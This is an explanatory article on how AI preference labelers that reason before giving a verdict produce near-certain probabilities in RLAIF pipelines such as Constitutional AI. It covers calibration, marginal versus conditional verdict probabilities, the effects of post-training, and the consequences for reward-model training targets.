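# Why AI preference labelers that reason step by step give near-certain probabilities, and what that does to reward models

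## How an AI labeler's verdict becomes a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to be an assistant whose answers people prefer. Workers compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these comparisons so that it can score any response. They then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model does some or all of the comparing. Researchers call this model a labeler, a judge or a feedback model.

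An AI labeler can give the probability that one response is better than another, while a human worker typically just marks the better one. The labeler can do this because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and developers can train the reward model directly on that number. When the labeler writes out its reasoning before the verdict (a chain of thought), the probability usually comes out close to 0 or 1. The reward model then learns from near-certain targets even on comparisons that divide people.

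### The Constitutional AI pipeline

In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. The only human oversight of harm came from a short list of written principles, the "constitution", and a few worked examples. The group had an assistant trained only to be helpful criticize and rewrite its own answers to provocative prompts, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. That model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a labeler compared them.

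Suppose a user asks about taking a painkiller with wine. Response A declines to answer and refers the user to a doctor. Response B gives the dose and adds a warning. Suppose also that 60 percent of people prefer B and 40 percent prefer A.

The labeler's prompt contains several solved examples of the task, followed by the user's conversation, one principle, the two responses as options (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". The labeler at this stage is a pretrained model that has only learned to continue text. Bai and colleagues read off the probabilities it assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text, without having it write an answer, and rescale them to sum to one. If the labeler puts 0.30 on "(A)", 0.45 on "(B)" and 0.25 on other continuations, the training target for B is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6.

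Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. Most ask, in varying words, for the less harmful or more ethical response, and a labeler following one of these would lean towards the cautious response A. Three of the 16 also warn against responses that sound preachy, accusatory or condescending, which counts against a refusal that tells an adult to see a doctor about a glass of wine. The painkiller comparison would therefore get a different target depending on which principle was drawn. The group generated one comparison per prompt, so each comparison was judged under only one principle, and the averaging took place only across the dataset. Their qualitative impression was that mixing principles made the reward model's behavior notably more robust than using one fixed principle.

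The AI labeler compared responses to 182,831 prompts for harmlessness. People trying to provoke an assistant had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a pretrained model generated the other 140,335. Bai and colleagues combined these comparisons with 135,296 in which human workers had marked the more helpful response, so the AI labeler supplied about 57 percent of the reward model's training data, including all the data about harm. The rest of the pipeline was ordinary RLHF. The reward model, which the group calls the preference model, learned to score responses, and its scores became the reward.

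In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google credit Constitutional AI as the first attempt at RLAIF and use a similar method. Their labeler chooses between the tokens "1" and "2", and the probabilities of the two tokens become the training target. They considered reading the verdict from a free-text answer or recording it as a plain win or loss, but kept the probabilities because these convey more information. They found that the order of the responses affects the labeler's choice, especially with smaller models, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. If the labeler gave response B a probability of 0.7 in one position and 0.5 in the other, the target would be 0.6.

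### What a soft label adds to a hard one

A hard label is a training target of exactly 0 or 1 for "response A is better". A soft label is a target between 0 and 1, read as the probability that A is better. In the painkiller case, the hard label that records the majority preference for B is 0, and the soft label that records the split is 0.4. A soft label is saturated when it is so close to 0 or 1 that it acts as a hard label.

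*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft preference label as an estimate of the true probability that one response beats the other. A developer can get it from a vote among several raters or from an AI labeler's scores. Applying a 50 percent cutoff turns it into a hard label, which records only the preferred response, so the probability can't be recovered from the hard label alone.

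How much this loss matters depends on the amount of data. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, take the true preference to be the share of the population that would choose a given response, and treat one rater's vote as a random draw from that population. If that share is 0.6 for response B, each vote misses it by 0.4 or 0.6, but the votes are right on average. Liu and colleagues prove that every answer scale that is right on average leads to the same expected loss, so with unlimited data, votes and soft labels favor the same reward model. With limited data, finer scales do better because they lower the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models fits random noise. In the paper's experiments, reward models trained on finer scales were more accurate than those trained on binary votes, both on data like the training data and on data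 unlike it.

In the painkiller case, a single vote has a standard deviation of 0.49 around the true 0.6, while a soft label of 0.6 has none. Averaging a hundred votes on the same pair would reduce the standard deviation to 0.05. But Constitutional AI has only one label per pair, so its reward model could average out noise only across similar comparisons.

The proof assumes that labels are right on average. Labels from raters drawn at random from a population split 60/40 meet this condition. If a labeler answers B with near-certainty every time, its average label is close to 1 instead of the share of the population that prefers B, and a larger dataset would only make the reward model fit this error more closely.

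Soft targets have also helped in knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another's output probabilities. Lee and colleagues note that training a reward model on AI labels is a form of distillation. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) reports a test in which a speech recognizer was trained on only 3 percent of the usual data. It reached 44.5 percent accuracy on test data with hard targets and 57.0 percent with soft targets, against 58.9 percent for a model trained on all the data. The soft targets came from a model trained on the full dataset, so part of the gain was knowledge of the missing 97 percent, passed on through the probabilities. This works only if the probabilities are good. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes a 2021 analysis in which the best teacher is the model whose probabilities are closest to the true ones,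 which is not necessarily the most accurate model.

### Calibration

The usual test of a model's probabilities is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. No finite sample allows a check at every value of p, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of correct predictions. A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the confidence. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the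 average gap between the two, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (number in bin / total) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a labeler judges 200 comparisons. On 100 of them, it gives its favored response a 70 percent probability and is right 68 times. On the other 100, it gives 95 percent and is right 75 times. The gaps between stated probability and accuracy are 0.02 and 0.20. Each group holds half of the verdicts, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.11, and 0.10 of that comes from the 95 percent group.

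A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not make a labeler useful. This labeler was right in 143 of 200 comparisons. If it had given its favored response a probability of 71.5 percent every time, its ECE would have been zero, but its probabilities would have given the reward model no information about which comparisons were close.

The choice of bins also affects the result. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each. If a labeler's probabilities cluster near 1, equal-width bins would put almost every verdict into a single bin, whereas equal-count bins would keep a difference between 0.93 and 0.999 visible.

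Bai and colleagues expected their labeler to be well calibrated because of results that Kadavath and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had published that year. Those experiments tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options with letters and the model had only to name a letter, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities, and calibration generally improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. The format helps because each option is a single token, so the probability of an answer isn't split among its possible wordings. The Constitutional AI prompt uses the same format, but for a different kind of question. The painkiller comparison has no settled answer, unlike a benchmark question about the first American president.

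Bai and colleagues also drew a reliability diagram for the 52-billion-parameter labeler, using comparisons that they had written and ranked themselves for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found its probabilities reasonably well calibrated. The full set has only 438 questions, too few to support a much stronger conclusion. Ten bins would hold about 44 questions each, and a bin with a true rate of 70 percent could show anything from about 56 to 84 percent by chance. The answer key also names one better response per question, so the diagram measures how often the labeler agreed with the researchers, not the share of people who would prefer one response.

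### The version with a chain of thought

In a further set of runs, Bai and colleagues asked the labeler to reason first. They rewrote the question as a conversation in which the human presents the exchange, the principle and the two options, and the assistant's turn begins with "Let's think step-by-step". Several examples with hand-written reasoning precede the question. The labeler continues the assistant's turn with an argument, and the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" come only after it. On the painkiller question, it might write that A is safe but leaves the user without an answer, that B gives the information along with a warning, and that B is therefore better.

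They also replaced the pretrained labeler with a model trained with RLHF for helpfulness, because such a model typically writes better reasoning.

| | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler | Pretrained language model | Helpful RLHF model |
| Form of the prompt | Multiple-choice question | Conversation |
| Solved examples | Question and answer | Question, reasoning and answer |
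| Text before the verdict | None | The labeler's own reasoning |
| Probabilities | Reasonably well calibrated | Typically close to 0 or 1 |

Bai and colleagues attribute the extreme values to the reasoning, and they clamped the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent before training on them. The change of labeler may be a second cause. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained by RLHF looked very poorly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, even without chain of thought. They were not surprised, since reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions onto whatever earns the most reward. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) also reports that RLHF generally worsens the calibration of probabilities from Llama-70B, an open model from Meta.

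Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the damage to calibration on three evaluations with a single temperature adjustment. For a choice between two options, this means dividing the logit, log(p/(1−p)), by a constant and converting the result back into a probability. They used a constant of 2.5, which turns 99 percent into 86 percent and 60 percent into 54 percent. They warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no such adjustment can undo.

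Lee and colleagues at Google separated the chain of thought from reinforcement learning by using instruction-tuned labelers that had never gone through reinforcement learning. To add reasoning, they first asked the labeler to explain which response was better, then appended the explanation to the original prompt and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before. The same model thus labeled with and without reasoning. Their measure of label quality, however, rounded every soft label to 0 or 1 before comparing it with the human choice, so 0.6 and 0.999 counted the same.

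## Why reasoning before the verdict pushes its probability to 0 or 1

Bai and colleagues attribute the near-certain probabilities in Constitutional AI to the labeler's written reasoning, which typically names the better option before the verdict. Without a chain of thought, nothing in the painkiller prompt names a winner, so the labeler's probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 reflect how close the choice was. With a chain of thought, the text before the verdict might end with "B gives the information along with a warning, so B is better." After that sentence, "(B)" is almost the only sensible continuation, even if the labeler could easily have written the opposite argument.

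In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a judge fills in a reasoning field and then a verdict field, choosing among four verdicts, one of which, "conflicting", lets it avoid taking a side. Across 279 responses, the probability of the verdict had a median of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. The paper counts 57 of these as overrides, where the judge took a side although "conflicting" was available, and in none of the 57 was "conflicting" among the twenty most likely tokens. The paper concludes that the verdict token records a choice the judge already made in its reasoning, so the absence of "conflicting" from those tokens is no evidence that the judge never considered it. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) also reports that judges' token probabilities saturate above 0.999 with structured output.

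A chain of thought can push the verdict's probability toward 0 or 1 without stating the verdict. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 200 math problems to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. They then repeatedly asked it to reason further and answer again with all its earlier reasoning and answers still in view. The model became more committed to repeating its answer without becoming more accurate. According to the paper, a single chain of thought also increases this commitment, though less strongly, whenever its argument converges on a conclusion, even if the answer never appears word for word. Telling a labeler not to name the winner until the end would therefore probably not bring back the 0.6.

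*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) compares models that answer at once with models that reason first, and finds that reasoning tends to raise their confidence in both right and wrong answers. The rise is larger for wrong answers. This may be partly because models are often already confident in the answers they get right, leaving less room for an increase.

### Conditional and marginal verdict probabilities

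Write x for everything the labeler reads (the conversation, the principle and the two responses) and c for one particular chain of thought. The number that a developer reads off after the chain is the conditional verdict probability, P(B | x, c). It is the probability of answering B given that the labeler has written c. The marginal verdict probability averages over all the chains that the labeler might have written, each weighted by how likely it is:

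P(B | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(B | x, c), summed over all chains c

Suppose that 60 percent of the labeler's reasoning chains favor B, and that each chain gives a probability of 0.99 to the response it favors. Averaged over chains, the probability of a verdict for B is then 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.598, close to the share of people who prefer B. But a developer who samples one chain records either 0.99 or 0.01. Either label is far off for this pair, though the errors would cancel on average across many similar comparisons.

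Reasoning first moves the uncertainty to an earlier point in the text. Before the labeler starts to write, its verdict has about 0.97 bits of uncertainty, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss. After the chain of reasoning, about 0.08 bits remain. Almost all of the uncertainty was about which chain the labeler would write, and the chain is already written when the labeler gives its verdict.

The probability moves toward 0 or 1 as the chain grows. At the start, 60 percent of the possible continuations end in favor of B. If the labeler first writes that A is safe but leaves the user without an answer, perhaps 85 percent do. If it then adds that B includes a warning, the figure might be 97 percent. If the chain instead opens with the danger to the liver, the figure might drop to 25 percent and end at 1 percent. The developer reads the probability at the end of the chain, which is extreme whichever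 path the labeler took.

The probability that a labeler gives without reasoning is also a different quantity, because reasoning can change the answer. On the 438 comparisons that Bai and colleagues wrote, chain of thought made larger models significantly more accurate, so a developer who skips the reasoning to get a soft label loses some of that accuracy. Bai and colleagues note that with chain of thought they could not extract soft labels without sampling several chains per comparison.

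### Sampling and settled bias

A labeler can give B a probability of 0.99 for different reasons. If its reasoning chains would split 60/40 and the developer happened to sample one that favors B, the label is extreme because of sampling. If nearly every chain would favor B but people are split, the label is extreme because of a consistent bias. If people also overwhelmingly prefer B, the label is correct.

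| Situation | A single label for B | Share of chains favoring B | Share of people preferring B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Settled bias | 0.99, almost always | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Clear-cut comparison | 0.99, almost always | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Running the labeler repeatedly on the same comparison, with a fresh chain each time, helps distinguish a verdict that depends on which chain was sampled from one caused by a biased labeler or an easy comparison. If the chains split 60/40, ten of them all agree less than 1 percent of the time (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). If 98 percent of chains favor B, all ten favor B about 82 percent of the time. When all ten agree, a developer still needs votes from several people on the same pair to tell whether the labeler is biased or the comparison is easy.

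The test works only if the labeler samples its words at random. A labeler that always picks the most likely next token writes the same chain on every run, so it looks unanimous even if its sampled chains would split 60/40. Its verdict could even be the one that only a minority of sampled chains would reach.

Bai and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities from five chains slightly improved accuracy further on their comparisons. If the five chains had always agreed, averaging could not have changed any verdict, so at least some of the extreme labels depended on which chain was sampled. The result can't reveal a consistent bias in the labeler, because the answer key contains only the researchers' own rankings. Averaging doesn't correct such a bias either, since a labeler that favors B in 98 of 100 chains still gives an average of about 0.97.

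### Why pretrained models are calibrated when they answer at once

A labeler's marginal verdict probability has to be estimated by sampling, and it may also be poorly calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of when such probabilities can be trusted. The researchers sample many responses to an open-ended question, group those with the same meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 responses amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70 percent. They call a model semantically calibrated if, for example, its answers with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. For a labeler, the two groups would be the responses that end in a verdict for A and those that end in a verdict for B, and the confidence would estimate the marginal probability of the more common verdict.

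A language model is pretrained to predict text, and its cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model is right on only 60 percent of the questions where it is 70 percent confident. If we count only whether the answer falls in the favored group, the wordings that express the answer it thinks most likely, its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60 percent on these questions would reduce the loss to about 0.673. Adjustments of this kind raise or lower the probability of every wording in the favored group according to the model's confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over the meanings of its answers if and only if no such adjustment can reduce its loss.

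They then assume that pretraining leaves no easy improvements unused. Earlier theoretical work partly supports this assumption, but nobody has proved it for language models. If it holds, a pretrained model will already make the adjustment whenever it is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely overall, it has to change the probability of its first token, before it has written any answer. It can do this only if it can already estimate how likely it is to end up at "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model has such estimates throughout its response, a small addition to the model is enough to make the adjustment. They therefore expect a pretrained model to be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct.

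With chain of thought, this condition no longer holds on hard problems. A model usually can't predict its final answer to a math problem before working through it. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that reasoning is useful for the same reason, since the model reaches an answer it could not have produced at once.

Reinforcement learning also removes the incentive for calibrated probabilities. Average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, but average reward need not be highest when they match. If one answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and its alternative with probability 0.4, a model that gives them 60% and 40% of the time earns 0.52 on average, while a model that always gives the first earns 0.6. A model trained this way could still be calibrated, but the theory gives no reason to expect it.

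Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in over 650 evaluations of pretrained and instruction-tuned Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school math), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level math), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for older OpenAI models). Each prompt contained five solved examples and asked for a single word or phrase, a complete sentence or, on the two math datasets, a chain of thought. The researchers sampled 50 responses per question.

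Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, and typically overconfident. On the math datasets, pretrained models were calibrated when they answered at once but not when they reasoned first, so the difficulty of math can't explain the miscalibration. In a further test on GSM8K, the researchers trained small add-ons to five pretrained Qwen models to predict the models' own answer distributions from the question. The add-ons did badly in the chain-of-thought settings and in one setting of the smallest model, and these settings also had the larger calibration errors.

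Surprisingly, pretrained models that reasoned were underconfident on both math datasets. On GSM8K, the most common answer among the 50 chains was almost always correct, but often had only a weak plurality. If 25 of 50 chains reach the right number and the rest reach various wrong ones, the measured confidence is 50 percent even though the most common answer is right. Each chain would probably still put nearly all its probability on the number it had reached. So on the same question, a model's probability conditional on one chain can be far too high while its marginal probability across chains is too low.

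Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by counting sampled answers, so their theory doesn't explain the 0.99 that follows a single chain of reasoning. The mechanism that Bai and colleagues describe does. The theory does give a reason to doubt the average over many chains too, because models that reason or were trained by reinforcement learning don't have to be calibrated at that level. Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the theory only on four datasets, all with correct answers. Even for pretrained models, it covers only questions that resemble the pretraining text and its answers. They would expect it to fail on a benchmark built from common misconceptions, where a settled bias may make nearly every sampled answer repeat the same mistake.

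### Post-training as a separate cause

The poor calibration that Kadavath and colleagues found in one RLHF model is common after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, even when the model writes no reasoning. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets and told them to reply with just a letter. Most were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate models were not better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, indistinguishable from zero). Even so, GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 86 percent of the time. Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's uncertainty information without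 erasing it.

Comparing models before and after post-training gives a clearer view of the cause. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested both versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They read off the probabilities of the four answer letters without letting the models reason first. They ran the post-trained versions both with a plain prompt and with the chat format, which divides the text into user and assistant turns. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in each condition.

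| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Post-training roughly tripled the average calibration error, and the chat format raised it a little more. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 percentage points with post-training and 1.1 with the chat format. Both changes increased the calibration error without chain of thought. Bai and colleagues switched to a post-trained labeler and a chat format at the same time as they added chain of thought.

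Post-training usually combines supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, with some form of training on preferences or rewards. Nakkiran and colleagues looked at these steps separately in one family of models built on Mistral 7B. The pretrained model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. The version also trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. It also suggests that labelers like those of Lee and colleagues, which had instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning, avoid part of the problem, though one family of models is weak evidence for that.

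Post-training can also affect the marginal verdict probability by making the chains more alike. In experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, instruction-tuned models that reasoned were overconfident on competition-level problems. The researchers measured confidence by counting the chains' answers, so this means the chains agreed with one another more often than they were right. The same kind of model was underconfident on grade-school problems, so the effect isn't uniform. Where the overconfidence occurs, drawing more chains won't remove it.

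Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in text presented as their own. They showed a model a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. On MMLU, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how the researchers asked about confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed gaps of 8 to 22 points.

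The probabilities were also incoherent. Only one of the four options in an MMLU question is correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100 percent. The average total ranged from 135 to 243 percent when the user gave the answer and from 198 to 315 percent when the assistant did. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this difference an ownership bias and suggest that a model treats having produced an answer as evidence that the answer is correct.

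A labeler that reasons is in a similar position, since it gives its verdict directly after an argument in its own turn. The experiments differ from that case in three ways, however. On MMLU, the researchers put each option in the assistant's turn themselves, so the models had not really produced the answers, although the gap also appeared with self-generated answers on other tasks. The researchers also measured a confidence judgment made afterwards, not the probability of the verdict itself. Finally, all the questions had correct answers, so it is unclear whether the same happens with preferences.

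### The lock-in account

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that a language model mostly uses its chain of thought to defend its initial guess. In their "hypothesis lock-in" model, the language model first draws a hypothesis, then writes reasoning conditioned on it. Each token is more likely to support the hypothesis than to contradict it, so longer chains look more consistent, and this raises the language model's stated confidence. Whether the answer is right depends only on the first draw. On the painkiller question, such a labeler would pick B 60 percent of the time, then argue for whichever answer it had picked.

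The theory predicts that accuracy stays flat while confidence grows. Hiremath and Hiremath also define the drift they are looking for as a U-shaped curve, in which calibration error falls with a little reasoning and rises again beyond some critical amount. To test this, they gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of 47 questions designed to trap a careless reasoner, told it to use no, light, medium or heavy reasoning, and then asked for its confidence as a number from 0 to 1.

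| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The reported calibration error rose and then fell, the reverse of a U. It dropped from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning, its lowest value. Accuracy went from 46 to 74 percent, so the answers were not fixed at the start. Average confidence, the sum of the first two columns of numbers, was already 0.95 without reasoning and had little room to rise. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that the curve doesn't match their definition and that real models can revise an early guess.

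The reported calibration errors also can't be right as they stand. An error of 0.015 is impossible alongside a gap of 0.245 between average confidence and average accuracy, unless the two numbers come from different sets of responses. With the binned formula that the paper uses, the error is never smaller than the gap, because differences in separate bins can cancel in the overall average but not in the error. The sample is also weak, since only 574 of 1,368 responses, across two models, were usable, and the researchers warn that uncertain answers may have been more likely to drop out. They tested the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, only without reasoning.

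The labels would be extreme even if the lock-in account were wrong. A labeler gives the same 0.99 whether it weighs both responses fairly and decides in its last sentence, or decides in its first sentence and then justifies that choice. A developer could tell the two apart by cutting chains off after the first sentence and sampling many continuations from each. Under lock-in, nearly all continuations of a given opening would reach the same verdict.

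There is also evidence that reasoning can improve calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought before answering, with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings, and their calibration improved as the chain of thought went on. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the models exploring alternatives and backtracking, and found that non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when prompted with examples of this kind of reasoning.

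This result concerns the confidence a model expresses, and it is compatible with verdict probabilities near 0 or 1. A labeler might consider both responses to the painkiller question at length and write that it is about 60 percent sure B is better. It would still put almost all its probability on "(B)" as the next token, because its reasoning favors B.

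## How sharp and how accurate reasoning labelers' probabilities are

Researchers use three numbers for a labeler's confidence. The token probability is what the labeler assigns to "(B)" as the next token, which after a chain of thought is the conditional verdict probability. The vote share is the fraction of repeated runs that end in the same verdict, which estimates the marginal verdict probability. The stated percentage is the figure the labeler writes when asked how sure it is. On the painkiller question, one labeler could have a token probability of 0.99, a vote share of 0.6 and a stated percentage of 80. Researchers have measured all three on comparisons with an accepted answer, where they can check the confidence against how often the verdict is right.

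### The same labelers with and without a chain of thought

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four labelers with and without reasoning. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which was built to evaluate text). With reasoning, the labeler wrote a brief explanation before its verdict. The researchers always took the most likely next token, so each prompt produced a single chain of reasoning, and they read the token probabilities after it.

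The comparisons came from two benchmarks. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair labeled as better. MT-Bench has 1,814 pairs with several human votes each. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on MT-Bench using only the 1,132 pairs where the voters were unanimous.

They asked for the verdict in three ways. In separate scoring, the labeler rates each response on its own from 1 to 9. In joint scoring, it rates both in one prompt. In ranking, it names the better response, as labelers do in the work of Bai and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues. They ran joint scoring and ranking with the two responses in both orders.

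The table gives the average standard deviation of the labeler's probability distribution over its possible answers, with the answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For ranking, if the labeler gives one response probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), which is 0.5 for an even split, 0.3 at 90 percent, and about 0.1 at 99 percent.

| Labeler and task | RewardBench, with reasoning | RewardBench, without | MT-Bench, with reasoning | MT-Bench, without |
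|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, separate scoring | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.041 | 0.116 |
| GPT-4o, joint scoring | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
| GPT-4o, ranking | 0.002 | 0.065 | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, separate scoring | 0.060 | 0.101 | 0.068 | 0.093 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, joint scoring | 0.054 | 0.106 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ranking | 0.215 | 0.318 | 0.186 | 0.331 |

Reasoning narrowed the spread in every row, most of all when GPT-4o ranked RewardBench pairs, where the average fell to 0.002. Each verdict with a probability between 10 and 90 percent would have added at least 0.3 to the total, so fewer than 1 percent of those verdicts can have been in that range, and nearly all of GPT-4o's soft labels after reasoning would be saturated.

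Llama-3.1-8B was much less certain. With reasoning, its spread was 0.215, about the same as if it had given its favored response 95 percent every time. GPT-4o was sharp even without reasoning, with a spread of 0.065, which matches that of a labeler that always gives 99.6 percent. The choice of model affected the spread more than the chain of thought did.

The effect of reasoning on accuracy depended on the task. For scoring, Wang and colleagues tried both the most likely rating and the average rating weighted by probability. If a labeler gives a response a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, the most likely rating is 7 and the weighted average is 7.4. With weighted averages, labelers did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. The cases covered four labelers, two kinds of scoring, and five test sets (MT-Bench and the four categories of RewardBench).

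When labelers scored each RewardBench response separately, removing the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with weighted ratings and 1.4 points with the most likely rating. This suggests that the reasoning had removed useful information about small differences between responses. After reasoning, a labeler might give both painkiller responses a 7 with near-certainty. Without reasoning, it might spread its probability over several ratings, which average 7.4 for B and 7.1 for A.

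Reasoning mostly helped in ranking, the format closest to preference labeling. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts after averaging the probabilities from the two orders.

| Labeler | RewardBench, with reasoning | RewardBench, without | MT-Bench, with reasoning | MT-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 68.6 | 80.0 | 76.5 |
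| Mistral-7B | 63.9 | 59.1 | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 69.7 | 48.8 | 75.4 | 33.4 |

On the same five test sets, reasoning gave better results in 13 of 20 ranking cases, 12 of them with the three small models. Prometheus without reasoning did far worse than chance on MT-Bench, so its large gain may partly reflect a prompt that didn't work for it. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two responses at once is harder for a model, so small models gain more from reasoning than they lose by giving less graded probabilities. For GPT-4o, the difference was under two points, and which method did better depended on the benchmark.

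The ranking experiments also show how much information the probabilities add to the verdicts. Suppose a labeler gives B 90 percent when B comes second and 40 percent when B comes first. Counting each order as one vote produces a tie, but averaging the probabilities gives B 65 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B with reasoning, averaging probabilities instead of counting votes raised RewardBench accuracy from 68.9 to 74.2 percent. For GPT-4o with reasoning, accuracy only rose from 88.4 to 88.6 percent, because its probabilities held little more information than its verdicts. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o's probabilities were slightly more spread out, it gained one point.

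Accuracy counts a wrong verdict the same however confident it was, so Wang and colleagues also report the mean squared error, which averages the squared difference between the labeler's probability and the target. The target is 0 or 1 on RewardBench and the average of the human votes on MT-Bench. With a target of 0 or 1, a wrong verdict at 70 percent has an error of 0.49, and one at 99.9 percent has an error of almost 1. When Llama-3.1-8B ranked pairs, reasoning reduced the error from 0.214 to 0.187 on RewardBench and from 0.135 to 0.126 on MT-Bench. For GPT-4o, the lowest error always came without reasoning, even on MT-Bench, where reasoning made it slightly more accurate on the unanimous pairs. Reasoning can therefore improve a labeler's verdicts while making its probabilities worse as training targets.

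These experiments used one prompt per task, brief explanations and a single chain per prompt. None of the four was a reasoning model of the kind Yoon and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues also found that chain of thought made severe position bias more common. With this bias, the verdict depends heavily on which response comes first, so a labeler can give a near-certain label that reverses when the responses are swapped.

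### Near-certain answers without any reasoning

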